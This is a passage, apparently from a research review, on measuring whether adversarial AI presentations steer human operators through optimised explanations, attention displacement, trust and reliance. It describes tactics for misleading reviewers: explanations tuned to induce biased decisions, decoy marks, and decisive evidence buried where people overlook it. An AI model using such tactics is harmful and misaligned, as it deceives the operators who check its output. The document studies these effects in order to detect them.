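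The experimenter also has to ensure that the neutral list is complete, or at least representative, and an AI reviewer may be little help. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested how well language models could tell faulty AI-written clinical notes from clean versions of them. Across eight reviewer setups, scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was added or altered content, and from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Guessing would score 0.5. It is safer to start from a full pool of findings and record which ones each list leaves out.

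### Explanations optimised with a model of human decisions

An adversary can optimise a presentation rather than guess which one will work. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) took a first step towards this. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or judged whether a short text was biased or toxic. They saw an AI's prediction and a score for each feature of the case. For example, the explanation might show that long working hours counted towards a high income and that the lack of a degree counted against it. The original scores came from SHAP and LIME, two standard methods for estimating how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

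The researchers first collected 15 decisions from each of 272 people and fitted a small neural network to them for each task. Given a case x, the AI's prediction ŷ and an explanation e, the network estimates how likely a person is to make each decision. A search procedure then looked for a new set of scores, e′, that solves this problem:

maximise P(y_h = target | x, ŷ, e′), subject to sign(Σ e′ᵢ) = sign(ŷ).

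The first part makes the target decision as likely as possible according to the network. The constraint requires the sum of the new scores to support the AI's prediction, so that the explanation does not openly contradict it. The prediction never changes. The procedure does not use the AI model, so the new scores need not describe how the AI reached its prediction.

For the adversarial version, Li and Yin chose targets that discriminated between groups. In the income task, the target was a high income for every man and a low one for every woman. In the reoffending task, the target was a prediction that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. They then gave new participants either the altered scores or the original ones, and compared participants' error rates for each group. For reoffending, the false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom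 participants expected to. The false negative rate is the share who did reoffend but whom participants expected not to. A larger gap in the false positive rate between Black and white defendants means less fair decisions. For the benign version, the target was the decision favoured by a statistical combination of human and AI judgement.

| Task | People used to fit the network | Network's accuracy | Adversarial scores: less fair decisions? | Benign scores: more accurate decisions? |
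|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 78 | 74% | Yes, in false positives (82 people) | Yes (77 people) |
| Reoffending | 80 | 79% | Yes, in false positives (92 people) | Yes (84 people) |
| Biased text | 72 | 65% | Yes, in false negatives (71 people) | Yes (69 people) |
| Toxic text | 42 | 76% | Weak evidence, in false positives (65 people) | No difference detected (46 people) |

The comparison groups had between 59 and 89 people each. "Yes" means significant at the 5% level or better, and the weak result for toxic text reached only the 10% level. Participants were already more than 80% accurate on toxic text with the original scores, which left little room for improvement. The main text shows the sizes of the effects in charts and gives significance levels rather than exact differences.

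The results are good evidence that a fitted model of behaviour can be used to steer people in either direction, but the adversarial effect is less consistent than the table may suggest. Fairness was tested on two kinds of error in each of four tasks, and three of the eight effects passed the 5% threshold, still well above the 0.4 expected by chance. The analysis also adjusted for participants' trust in the AI, which the exit survey measured after they had seen the explanations. If the altered scores changed trust, this adjustment could distort the estimated effect. The benign groups were recruited in a later round, so differences between the rounds may have contributed to the gain in accuracy.

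Li and Yin found no significant differences in how transparent, useful or trustworthy people rated the altered and original explanations, and concluded that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. The ratings support this only indirectly, because participants did not have to say whether someone had tampered with the scores, and Li and Yin did not report an equivalence test.

There seems to be no direct replication of the adversarial test, but *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extended the general approach to ordinary language. Participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a short text. The explanations listed features to look for but gave no verdict. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers and trained a simulator to predict them. They then trained a language model to write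 explanations that the simulator predicted would lead people to the right answer.

In a new randomised experiment, people with these explanations were right an estimated 63.7% of the time, 8 to 12 points more often than people with explanations from other training methods. One of those methods rewarded explanations that an AI judge preferred, and another rewarded the model for classifying the texts correctly itself. (Accuracy in the first round of data collection was 51.3%, but those were different participants, so the other training methods are the better comparison.)

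Shu and colleagues criticise Li and Yin for selecting explanations that produce a target response instead of helping people understand the case. But producing a target response is the capability that matters in a study of manipulation. Shu and colleagues' own result shows that optimising against recorded decisions can work for written explanations too. It does not show how large an adversarial effect would be, because a misleading explanation has to overcome the evidence, which supports an explanation that leads towards the truth.

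### The strength of the adversary

Marusich and colleagues detected no effect of explanations on accuracy in an experiment with 320 participants (p = 0.44), but the adversary was weak. GPT-4o wrote the persuasive explanations in response to a one-off instruction about style, and nobody selected them for their effect on people. The explanations also supported the model's own best prediction, right or wrong, so no version was designed to get errors accepted. The result therefore provides very little evidence about explanations that an adversary has optimised to make people accept a particular wrong answer.

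Even in this weak version, the explanations changed how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). People who saw explanations followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong. Gains on right predictions can cancel losses on wrong ones, so overall accuracy may stay level even while the presentation influences people in almost every case.

A longer or more elaborate presentation is not necessarily a stronger one. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, a list of psychological tactics added no detectable effect to a simple hidden goal. What makes an adversary strong is selection by results, and a simple calculation shows how much that can add. Suppose an adversary has 20 slanted reports whose true steering effects average 2 points, with a standard deviation of 6 (the numbers are invented). An experimenter who tests one of them at random will probably find little. The largest of 20 values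 from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best report would have an effect of about

2 + 1.87 × 6 ≈ 13 points.

The adversary still has to find that report. If small pilot tests add random error with a standard deviation of 6 points, the report with the best pilot result will have a true effect of about 10 points on average, but its measured effect in the pilot will average about 18. An experimenter who plays the adversary therefore has to test the selected report again on new operators, as Li and Yin did with their optimised scores.

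To judge a null result, a reader needs to know how many candidate adversarial presentations the experimenters tried, how they chose among them, how many human decisions they used to produce them, and which parts of the display they could change. Li and Yin used about 4,000 decisions to fit their networks, and Shu and colleagues used more than 21,000. A company that records what its operators do could collect more than that in ordinary use and adapt the presentation to each operator over time.

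Li and Yin compared optimised scores with honest ones, so their experiment does not show how much of the effect came from the optimisation. An additional group with slanted but unoptimised scores would have shown this. If the steering effect grows from the hand-written version to the best of 20, and again to the optimised version, then a null result for the hand-written version is weak evidence that operators would resist a stronger one. If all three effects are near zero, with intervals narrow enough to exclude any effect that matters, the experimenter can claim that operators resist adversaries up to the strength of the optimised version.

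## Measuring where the operator's attention goes

If more analysts close a dangerous alert after reading a slanted report, some may never have looked at the address's bad reputation, while others may have read it and accepted the AI's reasons for ignoring it. Moving the reputation to the top of the page would help the analysts who overlooked it but do little for those who discounted it. Both groups make the same decision, so experimenters have to measure attention separately to tell them apart.

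### How eye tracking works

An eye tracker is usually a small camera near the screen, with infrared lights that reflect off the surface of the eye. Software works out where the person is looking from the position of the reflection relative to the centre of the pupil. The eyes move in jumps, called saccades, and pause between them (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019, *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*). A pause of at least about a tenth of a second counts as a fixation, and people take in fine detail mainly during fixations.

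The experimenter marks areas of interest on the screen, such as the box containing the reputation result, and calculates a few standard measures.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation count | Number of fixations in the area | It rises if the text is hard to read, as well as if it is important |
| Dwell time | Total time the gaze spends in the area | A long dwell may mean careful thought or confusion |
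| Time to first fixation | Time from the start of the case until the gaze first enters the area | It has no value for operators who never look there |
| Coverage | Share of the image or page that comes within a set distance of the gaze | It depends heavily on the distance chosen |

Technical choices affect all of these measures. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists look for nodules on chest X-rays, with and without boxes presented as AI output. They counted the gaze as on a nodule if it fell inside the nodule's box or within 50 pixels of it, a margin of about 1.1 degrees of visual angle that allows for the width of sharp vision. They also required the tracker to have captured more than half of the gaze samples. For one radiologist, all 96 X-rays with correct boxes met this standard, but only 74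 of the same 96 did without the boxes. The researchers kept only X-rays with usable data in both conditions so that they compared the same images, but the excluded images may have been unusual in some way.

### Attention displacement

In a test of manipulation, the most important area of interest is the one with the decisive evidence, meaning the evidence that should settle the case. For the laptop, this is the bad reputation. Attention displacement is the fall in the decisive area's share of dwell time when the presentation changes from neutral to adversarial:

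displacement = (decisive dwell ÷ total dwell, neutral) − (decisive dwell ÷ total dwell, adversarial).

Suppose analysts spend an average of 40 seconds on either version of the report (the numbers are invented).

| Area of the report | Neutral | Slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reputation (decisive) | 12 s (30%) | 6 s (15%) |
| Resemblance to a software update | 8 s (20%) | 18 s (45%) |
| Recommendation | 8 s (20%) | 8 s (20%) |
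| Other log entries | 12 s (30%) | 8 s (20%) |

The displacement is 30 − 15 = 15 percentage points. A negative value would mean the new presentation had drawn attention towards the decisive evidence, as a good highlight should.

The share of time spent on the evidence can fall even if analysts read it just as carefully. If extra text made analysts spend 80 seconds on the slanted report, 12 seconds on the reputation would again be 15%. The experimenter should therefore report the time in seconds as well as the share. The analyst's decision matters too, because an analyst may need only a second to read the words "known malicious".

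Researchers should choose the decisive area before collecting data, so that nobody can pick the area that shows the largest effect. If the slanted version moves the evidence, the area has to move with it. Operators who never reach page two have a share of zero and must stay in the average. Time to first fixation leaves them out, so it can look normal even if half of the operators never saw the evidence.

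Looking more at the AI's output does not by itself count as displacement. Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, tracked the eyes of 13 people who played a rescue game with and without advice from a language model. With the advice, players scored more points and looked more at the chat panel and less at the scene, but they did not save detectably more victims. Asking for advice also revealed the victims' hidden health for five seconds, so players had a good reason to use the assistant, and the decisive evidence was partly in its output. The paper also reports that experts kept checking the scene while novices relied on the AI more passively. However, the "experts" were people who did well on two short tests of visual attention, not people with rescue experience, and 13 participants are too few to say much about differences between groups.

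### Measures that need no eye tracker

Eye tracking usually requires people to come to a laboratory, which is why many of these experiments have between three and 25 participants. Records of what operators open are much easier to collect. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, counting opened documents showed that people who were given an explanation read less of the evidence. People may open a document without reading it, so the time it stays open is worth recording too.

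For a display that fits on one screen, the experimenter can cover each field and make the operator click to reveal it. The computer then records which fields the operator opened, in what order and for how long. This works over the internet with hundreds of people, but a click takes more effort than a glance, so operators may look at fewer fields than they normally would. Covering the fields also hides any highlighting on them, so the method is unsuitable for testing whether highlights draw attention.

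Another option is to ask operators afterwards what they saw. *Modeling Object Attention in Mobile AR for Intrinsic Cognitive Security* (Dirksen, Kumaran and colleagues, 2025) uses recall as a stand-in for attention. It pools 1,152 recall questions from four studies of augmented reality, in which a headset adds virtual objects to the wearer's view of the real world. Participants searched for virtual gems, then answered questions about other objects along the way, such as a fire hydrant. Recall depends on memory as well as attention. In the three studies that asked each person about six to nine objects, some participants remembered everything, but in the study that asked about 18, nobody got above 78%. The score also covers only objects that were really there, so someone who always answered "yes" would appear perfectly attentive. Questions about absent objects would catch this.

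An experimenter can also plant something that an attentive operator should notice. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) asked physicians to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either an examination finding in the wrong place or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. In an alert, the planted item could be a log entry that shows a second infected machine. It should be something the operator is expected to report, because an analyst who notices a joke in the logs may not mention it. Radiologists, for example, are typically expected to report significant findings even when they were looking for something else (*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*). A planted item works only once or twice per person, since operators who discover one will start looking for others.

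### Three ways to miss the evidence

Eye tracking can help sort radiologists' misses into three types, an approach that began with research by Kundel and Nodine in the 1970s. As Brunyé and colleagues recount, radiologists searched chest X-rays for nodules while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Kundel and Nodine counted a miss as a search error if the radiologist never fixated on the nodule. They counted it as a recognition error if the radiologist looked within 2.8 degrees of the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds, on the assumption that the radiologist had not picked it out from its background. They counted it as a decision error if the radiologist looked for longer, because the radiologist had probably recognised something there and dismissed it. About 30% of misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

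The same division can separate an effect on attention from an effect on trust. In the earlier example, 40% of analysts wrongly close an alert after reading a neutral report, and 60% do so after reading a slanted one. The table shows two different slanted reports with this same steering effect. The numbers are again invented and are per 100 analysts.

| What happened to the bad reputation | Neutral report | Moved to page two | Explained away |
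|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst did not look at it | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Analyst looked too briefly to take it in | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Analyst took it in and dismissed it | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total who closed the alert | 40 | 60 | 60 |

A report that moves the evidence to page two influences analysts only by reducing the attention they give it. A second report that explains the evidence away leaves their attention unchanged but persuades them to discount what they have read. An experimenter who measured only dwell time would wrongly conclude that the second report was harmless.

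The time limits need adjusting for other tasks, because an analyst can't read a line of log data in the 600 milliseconds in which a radiologist may recognise a nodule. For text, it is safer to ask the analyst what the address's reputation was. An analyst who closed the alert but answers correctly took in the evidence and dismissed it. Experts also don't always work in the order the division suggests. Brunyé and colleagues describe later work in which experienced radiologists seemed to detect a cancer from a first overall impression, before searching the image.

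Trust can also affect attention. An analyst who believes the assistant is nearly always right may not turn to page two. The division would record the evidence there as not looked at, even though the original cause was trust. It shows the stage at which the evidence was lost, but not why. To find out, the experimenter could keep the layout fixed and change only what analysts know about the assistant's past accuracy. If they open page two less often when they know of a better record, trust is affecting where they look.

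People can look directly at something without noticing it. Drew and colleagues asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five lung scans for nodules. Each scan consisted of 100 to 500 images, and in the last scan the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla that faded in and out over five images. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives its size as 48 times that of the average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. With so few participants, the 95% interval for the share who miss it is about 64% to 93%.

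The gorilla result shows that fixating on a piece of evidence is poor proof that an operator has taken it in. An adversary could exploit this by giving operators a narrow task, such as "check whether the traffic matches the update schedule", and leaving contrary evidence in plain view. The result doesn't show that radiologists would miss 83% of important findings, because the gorilla was dark, had no medical meaning, and looked quite different from the bright nodules they were searching for. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* lists other experiments that used clinically relevant objects, such as a large breast mass.

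### AI marks that help radiologists

AI marks on mammograms (breast X-rays) show how steering attention can help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The radiologists worked both without AI and with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious regions and scores each from 1 to 100.

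The radiologists' area under the curve improved from 0.93 to 0.97. This is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Radiologists also fixated on the cancers for longer, averaging 5.4 seconds compared with 4.4 seconds unaided. Their fixations covered less of the breast area (9.5%, down from 11.1%), and reading time did not change detectably. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers catch, rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, but the increase was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

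In *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Gommers interprets the marks as visual cues. She suggests that low scores reassured radiologists and high scores prompted a more careful second look. This is plausible, but the experiment only compares reading with and without AI, so it does not separate the effect of the marks from that of the scores. A radiologist may look longer at a region because a mark caught the eye or because a score of 85 made the region seem worth checking.

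The timing of the marks may also matter. In this study, AI did not detectably shorten the time to first fixation on a cancer (3.4 seconds unaided and 3.8 with AI). The radiologists turned on the marks while reading, so they may often have found the cancer before the marks appeared. In the chest X-ray study by Matsumoto and colleagues, the boxes were visible from the start, and readers reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner.

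Coverage rose by 10.5 percentage points with the boxes in Matsumoto and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, but fell in Gommers and colleagues' study. The sizes of these changes can't be compared, because Gommers and colleagues counted the area around fixations, while Matsumoto and colleagues counted every square that the gaze path crossed. It is harder to explain why the changes went in opposite directions. Matsumoto and colleagues analysed only images with a correct box, and their three readers always saw the boxes in the first session. The readers may have searched more thoroughly in that session because the images were new to them, regardless of the boxes.

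### When the AI misses the cancer

If an AI draws attention to the regions it marks, it may also draw attention away from cancers it has missed. A study led from the University of Nottingham, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, tested this with 10 experienced readers from the UK's breast screening programme. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), an abstract of the same work, describes the design. The readers interpreted 60 cases without AI, then interpreted them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors. The system had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. It had correctly marked 26 cancers and cleared six healthy women.

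On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The typical reader caught about ten of them alone and five or six with the AI. Readers did better with the AI on the healthy women it wrongly flagged, correctly clearing a median of 39% of them, compared with 21% unaided.

The changes in gaze were tiny by comparison. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives median reading times of 25 to 34 seconds, depending on the number of marks, so the difference is about one fixation per case. Fixations were also slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56. AuntMinnie reports this second change for the missed cancers, but Taib and colleagues' abstract reports it for the false alarms,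 as does Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, which quotes the researchers on a "more superficial review" of false alarms.

Taib and colleagues conclude that readers missed cancers because they searched less when the AI failed to mark the right area. But a fixation rate is an average over the whole reading, so it does not show whether readers never looked at the cancer or looked at it and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. Sorting the misses by gaze, as Kundel and Nodine did, would help separate these explanations. A fall of 32 points in sensitivity seems large for the loss of one fixation per case, so an effect on judgement is at least as plausible as an effect on attention.

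All readers worked unaided first, so anything else that changed between the rounds could also have contributed to the results. In both sets of AI errors, readers recalled fewer women for further tests in the second round. If they had simply become more reluctant to recall anyone, sensitivity would have fallen and more healthy women would have been cleared, even without any influence from the AI. That reluctance should also lower sensitivity on the cancers that the AI marked correctly, so results on those cases could be used to test for it. Hall quotes the researchers as finding no change in gaze for correct AI suggestions, which is some evidence against a general drop in effort. Giving half of the readers the AI first would have addressed the effect of order more directly.

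The study also has no adversary. The errors were the system's own, and there was no neutral presentation of the same AI output, so the 32 points are the effect of flawed assistance and not of a misleading display. An adversary could do more than make occasional errors. It could leave unmarked the cancers that readers find hardest and place a mark elsewhere as a decoy. Matsumoto and colleagues included 12 X-rays with exactly this combination, but they did not compare readers' gaze on them. (A Milan study did give radiologists deliberately incorrect advice, which they followed in about a third of cases, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports.)

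Averages may hide large differences between readers. In another 12 of the X-rays, Matsumoto and colleagues left the nodule unmarked and showed no other box. One radiologist got 67% of these right in the session without boxes and 17% in the session with them, while the other two did slightly better in the session with boxes. The sample is very small, but the results suggest that a display can seriously mislead one operator while doing almost no harm to most others.

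### Cues that operators do not report

Asking operators whether a presentation influenced them is much simpler than tracking their attention, but it is unreliable. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) shows why in a simulation of drone command. Twenty-five students, most of them in military training, protected a convoy by directing three drones from a room of large screens, while an eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map display. The system showed a warning message, a colour change or a blinking box if a participant did not look at the relevant place within three seconds of a drone being destroyed or the convoy entering a threatened area. Each participant completed one mission with these cues and one without.

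Participants performed better with the cues (p = 0.013), and 88% reported not noticing them. Jei and colleagues describe the cues as subtle and suggest that information people do not consciously notice may have improved their decisions.

The result needs careful reading because the benefit appeared only among participants who did the mission without cues first. Those who had the cues first performed about equally well in both missions. Practice could produce this pattern. If the cues add c points to the score and practice adds p points to the second mission, the difference between the cued and uncued missions is

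c + p for people who had the cues second, and c − p for people who had them first.

If the benefit from the cues (c) and the benefit from practice (p) are about equal, the cues will appear to help one group a lot and the other not at all, even though they help everyone. Because the order varied between participants, practice largely cancels out of the overall comparison, which still favours the cues. The same pattern would arise if the cues helped only people who already knew the task, and 25 participants are too few to rule that out.

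The gaze data do little to explain how the cues worked. Participants spent less time looking at the convoy's health bar in the cued mission (a median of 13.2 seconds, compared with 19.0), but the health bar had no cues. Jei and colleagues suggest that the convoy was in less trouble and needed less watching. They found no significant change in gaze for the areas where the cues appeared. Two of the 16 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and about one would be expected by chance alone.

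The 88% figure is also weaker evidence of unconscious influence than it seems. The set interview question that came closest to testing this asked whether participants had noticed anything different between the two missions. Someone could read a warning and act on it without thinking of it as a difference. Some participants described doing almost this, including one who said that on seeing a message about a destroyed drone, they would check the map to see whether it mattered.

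An operator may therefore fail to notice a cue, notice it without realising that it is part of an intervention, or recognise the intervention and deny that it had any effect. A single question cannot distinguish these cases. It would be better for the interviewer to start with an open question about what the operator saw, then show pictures of real and invented cues and ask which had appeared, and only then ask whether the cues had influenced the operator. Operators who were shown no cues should answer the same questions, because some of them will report cues that never appeared. Even then, a denial is weak evidence about the steering effect, which the experimenter has to measure from behaviour.

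### Mixed-reality testbeds

A mixed-reality headset combines virtual objects with the wearer's surroundings, so an attacker who controls the software can alter part of what the operator sees. *CAESAR* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source testbed for studying such attacks. Teams search a building for hostages while avoiding fire, gas and computer-controlled enemies. The testbed records each person's head position, gaze direction and point of focus, the names and positions of the virtual objects in view, and the time and type of each attack. At intervals, participants also answer a pop-up question about how much they trust the system.

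These records would be enough to calculate attention displacement, because the experimenter would know when a hazard was visible, whether the person looked at it, and whether a false label or decoy was present at the time. The testbed can show false information about a hazardous object or display it in the wrong place. It can also slow the display, disrupt tracking and interfere with the network.

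The user study tested only delays in the display, and Zhu and colleagues report no gaze results. Twenty-two people worked in pairs on five virtual floors, with delays of 0, 17, 62, 9 and 25 milliseconds in that order. Teams rescued more hostages under the longest delays, and trust was slightly higher with delays of 9, 25 and 62 milliseconds than with none. The researchers suggest that teams adapted by starting rescues earlier, and they doubt that familiarity with the task fully explains the results.

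However, familiarity fits the trust results better than delay does. The condition without a delay always came first. Compared with that condition, trust was not significantly different on the second floor but was higher on the third, fourth and fifth. Trust did not increase steadily with delay. It was higher than without a delay at 9 and 25 milliseconds, but not detectably higher at 17. The time to the first rescue follows the same pattern. The study shows that the testbed can run a complete experiment with people, but it provides no evidence on whether misleading content changes what they look at or believe.

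Dirksen and colleagues want to use their recall data to defend against attacks on attention. In one example, an enemy fires a flare to draw a soldier's gaze away from an outpost. They propose predicting which important objects a person is likely to overlook, so that the headset can highlight those objects or remove clutter. Their statistical model, which used features of the object, the scene and the person, explained about 25% of the variation in recall.

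The strongest predictor in the model was the person's state, whose main component was whether participants knew that a recall test was coming. They knew this only in the fourth study, which was also the hardest, and the researchers found that this knowledge had no effect within any single study. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict attention therefore comes from distinguishing between the studies. Lighting, which the abstract lists among the main influences, had a weight of only 0.06 within its group of features, compared with 0.96 for how long the object was in view. The researchers have not yet tested the model against an attack or used it to adjust a display. An adversary could also use a better version of the model to find objects that people tend to overlook and hide the decisive evidence among them.

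## Measuring trust and reliance

An analyst who reads about the bad reputation and still closes the alert may trust the assistant, or may just want to finish before the shift ends. Their gaze could look the same in both cases, so experimenters have to ask about trust and observe reliance as well as measure attention.

### Why ratings are not enough

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and cites earlier research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Twenty of them also collected ratings, such as confidence, trust or mental effort. Raees and Papangelis conclude that these ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.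 For example, someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them.

A presentation can also change reliance without changing trust. Li and Yin's altered scores changed some decisions but had no detectable effect on ratings of trustworthiness. A friendlier tone might instead raise the ratings without changing decisions.

Answers about trust also depend on how the question is worded. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) asked participants how much they trusted an AI system, whether they trusted its information to be correct, and whether they would trust it more than other humans. An analyst could easily trust the system's information to be correct but not trust the system more than other humans.

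### A trust game in six countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared these answers with behaviour in a trust game, a standard economics experiment. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the AI. The number sent was the measure of trust. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. For example, a participant who sent 40 points kept 60, and the AI received 120. If the AI returned half, the participant finished with 120 points, and if it returned nothing, the participant finished with 60.

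The 2,400 participants came from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Before the game, they chatted with one of four versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Some versions had more humanlike design features, such as a name, an informal style and varying response times. Some were warmer and more sociable, and some combined the two.

The version with both sets of features seemed more human to participants than the plainest version, but they did not trust it more in the game. The difference in points sent was 0.002 standard deviations, and an equivalence test ruled out differences of 0.20 standard deviations or more. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly across the whole sample either.

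The results for individual countries were less uniform. Self-reported trust rose in Brazil with the more humanlike chatbot and fell in Japan with the version that had only the humanlike design features. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe these changes for self-reported trust but not for the points sent. The chatbot may also have changed the points sent by an amount too small to detect, because each version had only about 100 participants per country, enough to detect reliably only differences of about 0.40 standard deviations or more. A significant effect on one measure and not on the other does not show that the two effects differ. An experimenter would have to express both in standard deviations and test the difference between them.

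The game also measures a particular kind of trust, which is whether people will make themselves vulnerable to an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, so a cautious person might send nothing even if they believed everything the chatbot said about food. Someone who enjoys gambling might send all 100 points to an AI they distrust. When an analyst has an alert to close, the relevant behaviour is what they do with the AI's advice.

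### First answer, advice, final answer

The usual way to observe this is the judge-advisor procedure. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts, researchers first used it to study advice between people, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial with an AI as the advisor:

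1. The participant reads a profile of a person, makes a yes-or-no prediction about them and rates their own confidence from 1 to 7.
2. The AI gives its prediction with an explanation, and the participant picks out the features it highlighted, which checks that they read it.
3. The participant makes a final prediction and rates their confidence again.

The first answer shows what the operator thought before seeing the advice. Without it, an experimenter cannot tell whether the AI persuaded the operator or the operator would have made the same mistake alone. The second confidence rating can also show influence even when the answer stays the same. An analyst who still wants to escalate, but whose confidence has dropped from 6 to 3, may give in on the next similar alert.

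Many studies report how often people agree with the AI (the agreement fraction) or how often they change their answer after seeing its advice (the switch fraction). Raees and Papangelis note that neither figure shows whether the advice was right. It is better to split the switches by whether the advice was correct. In the invented example of the crossed design, 30% of analysts wrongly closed the dangerous alerts without AI. When the AI gave wrong advice, 40% did so after a neutral report and 60% after a slanted one. If these analysts had given a first answer before seeing the report, and nobody who already agreed with the AI had changed their mind, the switches per 100 analysts would be as follows.

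| | Neutral report | Slanted report |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice: switched to it, out of 70 who were right at first | 10 (14%) | 30 (43%) |
| Correct advice: switched to it, out of 30 who were wrong at first | 15 (50%) | 22 (73%) |

With the neutral report, 40 analysts accept the wrong advice, but only 10 of them change their minds because of it. A simple over-reliance rate would count all 40. Researchers call the share who switch to correct advice "relative AI reliance" and the share who keep a correct answer against wrong advice "relative self-reliance". Here, the slanted report raises relative AI reliance from 50% to 73% and lowers relative self-reliance from 86% to 57%.

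Analysts give their first answers before they see either report, so grouping them by those answers preserves the random assignment. This becomes less reliable over many cases, because slanted reports on earlier alerts may affect an analyst's first answer to a later one.

In experiments, people often stick to their first answer when an AI disagrees. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they gave up their own correct answer in 20% of cases. None of the experiments presented the AI's answers adversarially, but the figures show that operators may under-rely on AI as well as over-rely on it.

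Asking for a first answer may change what operators do. An analyst who has just chosen "escalate" may defend that choice and resist a slanted report that would have misled them if they had read it first. Results from this procedure may therefore underestimate steering in workplaces where the AI's report comes first. Adding a group that gives only a final answer would show how much asking for a first answer changes the results.

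### Weight of advice

If the answer is a number, the experimenter can also measure how far the operator moved. The weight of advice is

(final − first) / (advice − first).

Suppose an analyst estimates a 70% chance that a laptop is infected, the assistant's estimate is 20%, and the analyst's final estimate is 45%. The weight given to the advice is (45 − 70)/(20 − 70) = 0.5, so the analyst moved halfway. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The formula works less well in other cases.

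| First | Advice | Final | Weight | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 45 | 0.5 | The analyst moved halfway |
| 70 | 70 | 60 | Undefined | The advice matched the first estimate, so the formula divides by zero |
| 70 | 68 | 60 | 5 | A small gap turned a modest change into a huge weight |
| 70 | 20 | 80 | −0.2 | The analyst moved away from the advice |
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 1.2 | The analyst went further than the advice |

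Researchers usually drop the awkward cases or limit the weights to a fixed range. A forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excluded cases where the advice was less than five units from the first forecast, and set weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. The weight on a personal AI's advice was then 0.41, while a model fitted to the forecasts gave an estimate of 0.55 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.70). The interval includes 0.41, so the two figures are compatible, but readers should check which one a study reports.

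Limiting the weights can hide a backlash. If a pushy report persuades most analysts but leads a few to move away from its advice, changing their negative weights to 0 makes the report look more effective than it was. Excluding cases where the advice is close to the first estimate is safer, because the presentation can't change either one.

An average weight of 0.5 may mean that every operator moved halfway toward the advice, or that half adopted it and half ignored it. The average also does not show whether operators were right to move, so the experimenter should report weights for right and wrong advice separately. A low weight does not show that operators resisted manipulation, because people tend to give advice less weight than their own judgement anyway, according to *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). The evidence of steering is the difference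 in weight between neutral and adversarial presentations of the same advice.

### Discrimination and acceptance threshold

Most operators accept or reject advice rather than average it with their own estimate. An adversarial presentation can lead them to accept more wrong advice by making good and bad advice harder to tell apart, or by making them more willing to accept advice of any kind. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies the theory to people who work with automated classifiers, and Berger and colleagues use it to model how people take advice from AI.

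Imagine that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Correct recommendations seem sounder on average, but the impressions vary and the two kinds overlap. The operator accepts a recommendation if the impression is above some threshold. If H is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts and F is the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

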